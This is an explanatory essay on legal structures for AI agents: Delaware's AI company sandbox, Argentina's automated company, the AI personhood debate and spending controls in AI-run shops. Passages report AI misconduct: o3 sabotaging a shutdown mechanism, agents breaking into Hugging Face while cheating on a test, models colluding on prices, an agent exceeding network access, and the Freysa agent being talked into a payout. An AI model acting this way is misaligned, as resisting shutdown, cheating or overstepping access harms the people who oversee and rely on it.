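Applicants have to describe the risks to the public, prove that they have enough capital and explain how they would end the test. They must also swear that they can terminate the AI agent. They can ask for exemptions from any Delaware statute, regulation or licence, but the agency responsible for a rule can refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and a rejected applicant can't appeal.

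The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, also administers the sandbox. The administrator can suspend a participant immediately and order the company dissolved on "reasonable grounds", which include harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents.

Each test must finish within 24 months after the company receives its registration number. The sandbox must start within six months after the bill becomes law and lasts 30 months. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. A company that registers in the tenth month of the sandbox would have about 20 months instead of 24. The draft requires participants to fulfil their continuing obligations or find somebody else who will, but it doesn't specify what happens to an AIC that still exists when the act expires.

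The public would see little of this. Quinn points out that the draft exempts many records submitted to regulators from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee must publish a final report within six months after the last test, but interim reports are optional.

### Could a non-profit use an AIC to host an AI system?

An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, "regardless of whether for profit". Its member can be a Delaware corporation, and the draft doesn't exclude nonstock corporations. On a plain reading, a Delaware non-profit could own an AIC whose stated purpose is to run an AI system that makes art or maintains a public archive. A Swiss or Cayman foundation couldn't be the member itself, but it could presumably own a Delaware LLC that is the member.

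The non-profit purpose alone wouldn't protect the money, because the member can change the purpose, take out surplus funds and collect whatever is left at dissolution. A member that is an ordinary company can keep those funds, while a charity must use them for charitable purposes.

A charity's board would also have to consider the duty to add capital. If a court enforced that duty for the $5 million accident, the charity might have to spend money meant for its own programmes on the AI's debts. To limit this risk, the board could keep most of the charity's assets in a separate organisation or buy insurance. Since the test lasts two years at most, an AIC would be better suited to an experiment than to running an AI system permanently.

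The trial would be a particularly poor fit for an AI system that speaks in public. Participants may test their product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC. Individuals aren't entities, so in Delaware's sandbox Luna could sell to a restaurant company but not to an ordinary shopper.

The AIC's disclosure duties have the same limit. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the liability shield exists, that Delaware doesn't endorse the product, when the test will end and how to complain. If an AIC ran an account like Truth Terminal's on X, the company behind X would be entitled to these disclosures because it makes a contract with its users, but the people who read the posts would not. The committee could require more disclosures, though again only to counterparties. A stricter committee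 might decide that posting to the public isn't a test with a counterparty and refuse the application.

### The case for the AIC

John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez made the public case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in Fortune on 14 July 2026. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds legal rules into AI systems and leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs.

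They argue that software will make contracts and pay suppliers whether or not legislators approve, and that a ban would probably fail. Giving such software a company makes its conduct traceable and gives injured parties a specific entity to sue for damages. If the United States doesn't offer the software a legal way to operate, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A temporary trial would let Delaware learn how these companies behave before it writes permanent rules.

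The argument that an AIC gives people a defined target to sue is sound but limited. Someone who deals with an anonymous wallet may never find out whom to sue, whereas an AIC has a registered office, a named member and some cash. But the operators most likely to hide offshore are the least likely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The trial would mostly attract businesses that already have an identifiable owner, and an AIC could leave their customers with fewer assets to claim against than before.

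Other supporters make more modest claims. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs the University of Delaware's centre for corporate governance, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, because so many companies register there. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told its members in June that the bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its stock trading platforms. He thinks nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong.

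Delaware also has a financial interest. Its more than two million registered companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. The trial wouldn't earn much. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, even 10,000 AICs would pay $10 million, about 0.5% of the $2 billion. Larger revenue would come later, if the legislature made the AIC permanent and it became popular.

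### The case against

WHYY reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andon Market supports his first point, since it runs without an AIC. An ordinary Delaware LLC can already use an AI agent and serve the public, and it has no minimum capital and doesn't have to close after two years. A business would choose an AIC mainly for the extra protection and the exemptions from state rules, so the trial may attract businesses that expect to need them.

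Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, also told Delaware Public Media that the liability protection would encourage the use of riskier models. His argument depends on liability being a weak deterrent for a company with limited assets. The capital test only partly answers it, because nobody yet knows how high the minimum will be.

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the proposal has no overarching plan for dealing with the harm that companies run by AI could cause. He hopes the officials would turn away dangerous applicants but sees little in the proposal to guarantee it. The draft does include a procedure for admitting and suspending companies, so his criticism applies better to its lack of standards. For example, it excludes no line of business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a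 small nuclear power plant. He laughed and conceded that it could, but said he didn't believe a company would do that.

Critics disagree about whether the liability shield is too strong or too weak. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts an AIC would give its owners the protection they want. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the likely outcome is an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*.

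The text gives some support to both. It protects an owner well against the claim that the AI acted on the owner's behalf, but not against a claim that the owner was negligent. The duty to add capital might also cancel much of the protection it does give. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the state is trying to shield anyone and says the aim is to define "where exactly liability lands", but the draft doesn't yet do that for the $5 million accident.

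In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. State senator Stephanie Hansen told WHYY that such incidents gave her pause. Callahan replied that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware is proposing a legal sandbox. He compared the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code. The distinction is correct, but a legal sandbox still relies on the member being able to stop the software. In a background paper obtained by WHYY, Norm Ai executives accept that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

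### Comer's inquiry and the draft's status

The proposal drew a congressional inquiry. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, sent Governor Meyer a letter dated 26 October. In it, he expressed concern that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

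Comer also raised the possibility of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he asked for documents by 9 November. The request goes back to 1 January 2025 and includes conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs".

His concern about outside influence has some basis, though no report shows that anyone broke a rule. Patibanda-Sanchez's department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media later found a $10,000 consulting payment in September to Nomos AI Inc, Norm Ai's legal name. It also reported that Callahan and another subcommittee member, Allan Kyle, are partners in an AI consulting business. Griffith said the subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and that its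 job was to find out how an AIC could be safe, not to look for vendors.

Meyer noted that the letter arrived just before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. The election may have weakened the inquiry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, so Comer will presumably lose his chairmanship in January 2027. A Democratic chair could continue the inquiry, and Burns's objections suggest that concern about the draft isn't confined to Republicans.

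At the end of October, the draft had not reached the governor or the legislature, because Delaware's wider AI Commission still had questions about it. Quinn confirmed on 19 November that nobody had introduced it. In its summary of 30 November, Fasken expected the legislature to take it up after returning in January 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax.

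### Argentina's automated company

In 2026, Argentina's government sent its Senate a general company-law bill that would create the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company. This type of company appears to be permanent because it is part of a general bill, whereas Delaware proposes a trial that expires. President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari exchanged views on the idea in the Financial Times.

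In August 2026, it was decided that an automated company must have a responsible human. Reports differ on whether this changed the bill or the original text already required one, and this is the main uncertainty. Both accounts could be partly right if the original text required a human somewhere in the company, for example as its legal representative, but did not make that person responsible for what the software does.

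The effect of requiring a responsible human depends on how the law words that person's duties. Argentina's existing companies law requires a company's administrators to act with loyalty and with the diligence of "a good businessman", and makes them personally liable for the damage if they don't. The directors of an Argentine corporation also can't delegate their office. A responsible human with the same duties would risk their own savings whenever they let an AI agent act unsupervised, and few people would accept the job without insurance. If the human only has to receive letters and sign forms, the requirement adds little more than Delaware's member representative, whom a claimant can find but has no obvious reason to sue.

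The August decision is the latest reported step. It didn't write the automated company into law, because a bill in Argentina has to pass both the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies.

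## Should an AI system be a legal person itself?

The Delaware and Argentine bills would create companies for AI agents to run, while the Bermuda Declaration calls for recognition of the agents themselves. These approaches would give the money to different owners, though people often discuss them as one proposal. If the owner of a company empties its bank account, the AI system that manages the company loses nothing of its own and can't sue. If the AI system were a legal person with its own account, the same withdrawal could be theft, and the AI system could go to court through a lawyer.

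### Managing a company is not the same as having rights

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that the law has two kinds of person. A company is a "fictional" person, because a legal act creates it and another can dissolve it, while a human is a "non-fictional" person, whom the law recognises but does not create. The state can change a company's rights as policy requires, but it can't lawfully withdraw a human's freedom from slavery.

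Setting up a company around an AI system creates a fictional person separate from the AI system. Alexander and colleagues compare this to a grandfather incorporating his art supply business. He is separate from the business, but he can legally control it because he is already a person. But an AI system with a company named after it would still be property and would have no right to control the company.

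They also see the legal person in the case of New Zealand's Whanganui River as an arrangement among humans, because a 2017 act set up bodies of Māori and government representatives to act for the river. This is an interpretation, since the act declares the river to be a legal person, under the name Te Awa Tupua. Still, the river can't instruct a lawyer, and humans have to decide what is in its interests.

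| Status of the AI system | Who owns the wallet? | Who can sue if somebody empties it? | Can a legislature withdraw the status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, as today | The operator | The operator | There is none to withdraw |
| Manager of a company | The company | Whoever controls the company's lawsuits | Yes |
| Legal person with limited rights under a statute | The AI system, if the statute allows it | The AI system, through a lawyer or guardian | Yes |
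| Person with rights like a human's | The AI system | The AI system, through a lawyer or guardian | Only within narrow limits |

### The practical argument and the ship

One argument for the third row of the table avoids any debate about consciousness. Like the Law Commission, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki treats personhood as a bundle in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take a similar view but put more weight on how freely a society can rearrange the bundle. An AI system could face penalties without having a vote, for example, or make contracts without anybody deciding whether it is conscious. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

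1. Personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve problems.
2. A legislature can grant part of the bundle without the rest, as it does for companies.
3. Some AI agents will cause harm when nobody can find a responsible human.
4. Making such an agent answerable in its own name would give the victim somebody to sue.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell under maritime law to pay a claim. This helps when the owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

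Alexander and colleagues answer that a lawsuit against a thing doesn't make the thing a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court had authority to decide who was entitled to the wine, but nobody thought the casks had rights or responsibilities. This seems right, and it makes the comparison an argument against personhood. If a court can sell a ship that isn't a person, a legislature could let courts seize an abandoned AI agent's wallet without making the agent a person.

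A ship is also much easier to seize than an AI agent. It has to enter a port eventually, it has a resale value, and there is only one of it. An AI agent can keep its money out of a court's reach if no one else holds its private key, and seizing one copy of its software does not affect the others.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks. When an agent's owner dies, the heirs ordinarily inherit the server and the wallet, so the agent still has an owner. The difficulty arises when nobody can identify the owner, and an anonymous owner is unlikely to register an agent as a legal person.

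The Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master set aside for a slave to manage, is a closer parallel to an AI agent with a wallet. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have compared AI systems to slaves who managed such funds. The slave could trade with the fund without being a legal person, and a creditor could sue the master for up to roughly the fund's value. A modern statute could copy this for AI agents and give creditors a defined sum to claim against. The comparison is uncomfortable because Roman slaves were humans whose own interests the law ignored.

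### Would personhood protect the makers?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person but think that humans would use the robot's legal status to shield themselves from liability. A manufacturer could blame the robot for the damage and tell the victim to sue it, even though the robot has no money and would not be affected by losing.

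One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that bought and sold tin to steady its price. It ran out of money in 1985 and left huge debts. It was a legal person, so when its creditors sued the member governments, the House of Lords held in 1989 that the governments didn't owe the debts. The governments later paid a settlement that covered only part of the creditors' losses.

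Chesterman applies the same point to self-driving cars. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages. He calls this "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. He also thinks AI doesn't need to be a legal person for commerce to work, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already covers contracts made through software. He thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person but none has to, and that all of them should refrain for now.

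A supporter of personhood can reply that a new defendant doesn't have to replace the old ones. When a shop's employee attacks a customer, the employee is liable, and the shop may be too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this point with a Wal-Mart employee in *How to Count AIs*. A statute could make an AI system liable and leave every existing claim against its maker intact. It could also require the AI system to carry insurance, so that people who won judgments against it could collect damages.

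This answers the objection in principle, but Bryson and her co-authors were predicting what manufacturers would ask for. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots gives their prediction some support. Alongside the idea of "electronic persons", it suggested limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. The fund would have helped victims whether or not the robot was a legal person, so personhood added little for them.

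### Would an AI system with property behave better?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some rights for AI systems would protect humans. They start with an AI system whose goals differ from ours. Humans who notice the difference can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to act against them before they notice. Humans who expect this have a reason to act even earlier. Both sides would do better if they left each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

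One proposal for reducing conflict between humans and AI systems is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI system that can keep what it earns has something to lose from a conflict, and each honest exchange gives both sides a reason to keep trading.

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose an AI system could steal 10 units today, after which humans would shut it down for good. If honest work earns it nothing, stealing is better. If it may keep 2 units a year, and each year it has a chance *p* of still being in operation the next year, honest work brings an expected total of 2/(1 − *p*):

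| Chance of continuing each year | Expected total from honest work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Stealing 10 |
| 80% | 10 | Neither |
| 90% | 20 | Honest work |

Developers often replace a model within a year or two, so many AI systems would be near the top of this table. A right to own property wouldn't restrain them much unless they cared what happened to the money after they were replaced. The argument also fails for an AI system powerful enough to take almost everything, because the 10 in the example would then be far larger, so it works best for systems that can do damage but are not that powerful.

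The AI system must also believe that humans will keep their side of the bargain. In a small test reported in early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude payment for cooperating, then donated money to a charity it had chosen. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the incentive would be more dependable if Claude could hold assets itself. They add that AI systems would presumably prefer rights that no legislature could take away. But Greenblatt and Fish kept their promise without any change in the law.

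Critics worry that an AI system could behave well until it had enough money to stop doing so. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would look for resources anyway, and that humans are safer if it collects them openly, where a court can confiscate them. This is persuasive for money in a bank account, but less so for money in a cryptocurrency wallet if only the AI system has the key.

Even well-behaved AI systems might gradually come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues say that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments can tax AI-run businesses and redistribute the money. Such redistribution depends on voters keeping control of the tax system while others own much of the wealth.

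### Does an AI system have interests of its own?

The moral argument for personhood is that people can wrong an AI system if things can go well or badly for the system itself, and that the law should then protect it. Brensing's precautionary proposal for a holding company relies on a version of this argument. The argument requires evidence that some AI systems have such interests, and a reason to think personhood is the right way to protect them.

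Evidence that software has a mind is hard to get because people so easily see minds in it. Chesterman recalls Eliza, a 1960s program that posed as a therapist by rephrasing what its users typed. Many users believed it understood them, even after someone explained how it worked. A language model is far more convincing, and it learned from text in which humans describe their feelings, so its claim to be afraid is weak evidence that it is.

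Alexander and colleagues accept that a legislature would have to choose a test for personhood, define it and find a way to apply it. But they point out that the drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about who counts as a refugee, yet settled on a definition that officials still use. Alexander and colleagues also think that nearly everyone would accept a being as a person if it was both sentient and able to act for moral reasons. That may be true, but it leaves open whether any given system is sentient, a question that officials don't face when they interview refugees.

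Personhood may also be the wrong protection. Animals can suffer, and many countries have laws against cruelty to them, but they are still legally property. A legislature could protect an AI system's welfare in the same way. The protection it needed would depend on its interests. If retraining harmed the system, a bank account would help little unless the system could use the money to prevent the retraining.

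A company wouldn't satisfy the moral argument either, because the rights would belong to the company and not to the AI system. Alexander and colleagues compare this to slavery, which societies ended by freeing the slaves, not by creating companies that owned them.

Their own case for personhood tries to avoid relying on the moral premise. They expect people to want to marry humanoid robots, leave them money or set them free, none of which anyone can do with an object. They think courts that kept classifying the robots as objects would issue contradictory rulings. They conclude that today's systems should remain objects but that some future, very human-like ones should have the kind of rights humans have.

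The weakness of this argument is that a legislature can avoid contradictions by refusing all of these requests. A law that bars everyone from marrying a robot or leaving it a house is consistent. It might be unjust to the robot, but that claim requires the moral premise again.

Strong rights would also make a dangerous system harder to deal with. A manufacturer would recall faulty cars, but recalling an AI model with a right to continued existence might violate that right. Alexander and colleagues reply that courts balance conflicting rights all the time, and that pausing software doesn't have to destroy it.

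### If a model runs as thousands of copies, which one owns the account?

These arguments all assume that there is one AI system to hold the rights. Suppose the bot from the first section runs as 1,000 copies and a new statute makes "the bot" the owner of its wallet. If each copy is a separate person, the statute doesn't specify which one owns the wallet. If all copies of the same model are one person, a copy that a thief runs on another server is also part of the owner. If each conversation is a separate person, the owner may stop existing when the conversation ends after ten minutes.

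Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that approved the connection.

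They distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's act to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into units that each pursue stable goals, so that a penalty affects the system that misbehaved. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing one is also useless, because she can give her money to the other first.

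Two copies of one AI model might have the same aim, or one might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul while the other has instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen with the same money. Updates can also replace a system piece by piece until little of the original is left.

An experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, hints at what models treat as their own survival. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less. When they added that the machine held the only copy of the model, the models that had already resisted did so more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The models could equally have been reacting to dramatic wording, so the experiment would be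 a poor basis for deciding who owns a bank account.

### A corporation run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question by giving the account to a company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It would work like this:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it.
2. The owner gives a master key to an AI system that acts as manager.
3. The manager issues limited digital permissions, called tokens, to copies of itself or to other models. One copy might be able to read network settings but not change them, and another might be able to buy things for up to $100.
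4. Anyone who deals with a copy checks its signature and its limits against a public registry.
5. The law treats every act signed with a valid key or token as the A-corp's own act, whichever copy performed it.

The A-corp would then own the wallet, and the 1,000 copies of the bot would own nothing. A bank wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same copy from one day to the next. The manager would still have to count tokens, because 1,000 copies that can each spend $100 can spend $100,000 in total.

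The A-corp handles thin identity well for ordinary business. Its signed acts can be traced to a named human, whose liability is limited by default to what they invested, though they can be personally liable for their own negligence or fraud. The design resembles Delaware's draft, which also has one AI manager and a disclosed owner but would require a minimum amount of capital. The A-corp relies more on courts to make owners pay when they have left a company with too little capital.

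The signature rule is weakest for accidents and fraud, where it matters most. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. Contracts will carry one because the other side will insist on it, but a drone that hits a pedestrian doesn't sign anything, and an AI agent planning a fraud has good reason not to. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary use won't cover these cases. They want the law eventually to require AI agents to register before taking significant public actions, and businesses to check the registration. Even then, an investigator would need other evidence to connect an unsigned act to an A-corp.

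The rule can also bind a company too easily. If a manager gives broad powers to a model that misuses them, the A-corp has no defence. Read literally, the rule would also leave the A-corp without a defence if a thief copied the master key.

The A-corp proposal's answer on thick identity is more speculative. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager with the master key should share real power only with systems that share its goals. An A-corp whose managers have different goals will waste its money and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and a fine should influence them as it influences an ordinary company, without anyone having to work out how many AI systems each one contains.

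Competition removes badly run companies, but it can take years, and the failures may hurt people in the meantime. With limited liability, the victims of a bankrupt A-corp would bear part of their losses themselves. LoPucki's worry about copying also remains. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital costs to discourage managers from creating endless new A-corps, but LoPucki found that registration can be very cheap.

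Arbel and colleagues mention a further difficulty in a footnote. If the AI manager wants to spend profits on its own goals, the human owner can take all the money out and close the company. They think a sensible owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the profits, as a kind of salary. But the AI system would have no right to this salary. It would also have no account of its own, since the A-corp makes ownership clear to a court by keeping the account out of the AI system's name. The A-corp therefore gives the AI system a weaker reason to cooperate than the property rights that Salib and Goldstein proposed earlier.

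There is no such shortcut for rights like a human's. Alexander and colleagues suggest that states could issue an AI system an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, but an official would still have to decide whether to issue one or 1,000.

### From Solum's trustee to the European Parliament

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. One objection was that a trustee who breaks the rules must pay for any resulting loss, and an AI system would have no money. Solum thought insurance could cover such losses. He gave more weight to the objection that software would lack the judgment to handle a situation the trust's founder hadn't foreseen.

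He also imagined an AI system that claimed constitutional rights for its own sake. He didn't think theories of personhood could settle such a claim in advance. He expected the answer to depend on how these systems behaved and how people came to treat them. More than thirty years later, the law still doesn't allow software to be a trustee.

The European Parliament came closest to officially supporting AI personhood. In its resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution wasn't a law, and Alexander and colleagues stress that it aimed to get victims paid, not to give robots human rights.

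In 2018, 285 politicians, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter. The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and declared in a resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The Commission's later proposal for an AI liability directive would have made it easier to sue existing persons, by requiring disclosure of evidence and presuming in some cases that the AI had caused the damage. The Commission withdrew that proposal in early 2025.

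### State laws that rule it out

Some American states ruled out legal personhood for AI before anyone raised the question in court. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a "person" in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249 of 2024, which Alexander and colleagues cite, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. All three laws also exclude animals and parts of nature, so they are partly a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes.

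None of the three expressly prohibits an AI system from managing a company. Because Bayern's method doesn't make the software a person, an LLC in these states could presumably adopt an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions. The software couldn't hold the title of manager where the company statute requires a manager to be a "person", as the uniform LLC act does. A state with such a law would also have to make an exception before copying Delaware's draft, which counts the AI manager as a person for limited purposes.

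Ohio's House Bill 469 goes much further. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in September 2025, and it was before a House committee late that year. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from being legal persons, owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. A Missouri bill from 2025, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar provisions. For the 2026 session, Oklahoma representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood that is closer to the Idaho law.

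If Ohio passed its bill, Aineko LLC couldn't appoint Manfred as its manager. But it could appoint a human who approved whatever Manfred suggested, so Manfred would still make the company's decisions without having formal control. A Delaware AIC doing business in Ohio might escape the rule, since Delaware law would ordinarily govern its management.

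## Who decides what the AI system may spend?

Whoever owns the wallet has to decide which payments the AI system can make without asking. Since 2025, several experimenters have let AI systems run small shops with real money. Most of the shops lost money, usually through ordinary mistakes such as low prices and needless orders, so a spending policy has to guard against such mistakes as well as theft.

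### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that the company ran in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. In the first phase, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

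Claudius lost money. Its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. It announced an end to the discounts after an employee questioned them, then brought them back within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. According to Anthropic, the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which were a joke among the staff, and priced them below cost.

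In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools. It could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it had to check with a human before every purchase. The shop now rarely lost money in a week, and it expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request.

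Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive and had it review financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A board that wants one AI system to check another's payments should at least use a different model, though nobody in this trial tested whether that helps.

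In one failure during the second phase, an employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to agree before another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The contract covered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, so a spending limit of $500 would have allowed it.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later ran a similar machine in their newsroom and tried to break it. Futurism reports that the AI system started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales, not profit, from seven vending machines.

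### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs gave its next agents bigger budgets. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by the AI agent Luna, and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the only parameters were to spend less than the $100,000 and make a profit.

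After five months, just over $60,000 remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model behind Luna had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). These figures probably leave out some costs. The shop had apparently spent about $60,000, which is the $40,000 drop in its balance plus the $20,000 in revenue. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which would leave only $2,500 for stock, furniture and wages. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, so it may pay them from a separate budget.

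Luna set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna also offered an employee a wage advance through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

It is unclear how much Luna decides alone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that humans still had to "rubber stamp" its decisions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. In September 2026 Andon Labs nevertheless opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives AI agents access to banking, email and other tools for running a company.

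The company's café in Stockholm has done worse. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that an AI agent called Mona had a budget of $21,000. Within about a month of the café's opening, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of it and sold $5,700 worth of goods. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when old orders dropped out of that text, Mona lost track of them.

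Some of the early spending went on setting up the café, but trade hasn't recovered since. Tuutti (2026) reported on 12 November in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

A limit on each payment probably wouldn't have prevented the glove purchase, because gloves are cheap and the supplier was presumably legitimate. A monthly supplies budget or a rule that the agent must check the stock list before ordering might have prevented it.

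Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each model manages a machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures are only roughly comparable because the human estimate is for the version without competing machines.

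The competing models also coordinated their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price fixing between real companies can be a crime, and a wallet limit cannot prevent it because agreeing on a price involves no payment.

AI agents have had modest success at raising money. In spring 2025, AI Digest told several agents in its AI Village project to choose a charity and raise as much as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month, mostly for Helen Keller International. Donors paid through a fundraising page, so the agents never had any of the money to spend.

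### Two wallets that paid out too much

Nobody can reverse a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet, so a single bad decision can lose the whole balance. In November 2024, players of a game called Freysa paid to send messages to an AI agent that guarded a prize pool and was instructed not to release it. The first message cost $10 and each later one slightly more, with most of the fees going into the pool. After 482 messages, the agent approved a transfer of $47,316.05 to a player, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*.

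The payout wasn't a theft, because the organisers had built the game around the possibility that the agent would pay out. Still, the agent had refused hundreds of times before a single mistake emptied the pool. An instruction in a model's prompt makes a bad payment less likely but doesn't block it.

Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that in February 2026 the AI trading agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent an X user its entire holding of a memecoin, worth roughly $250,000. The transfer was about 1,000 times the intended amount, and Sikder attributes it to a technical error.

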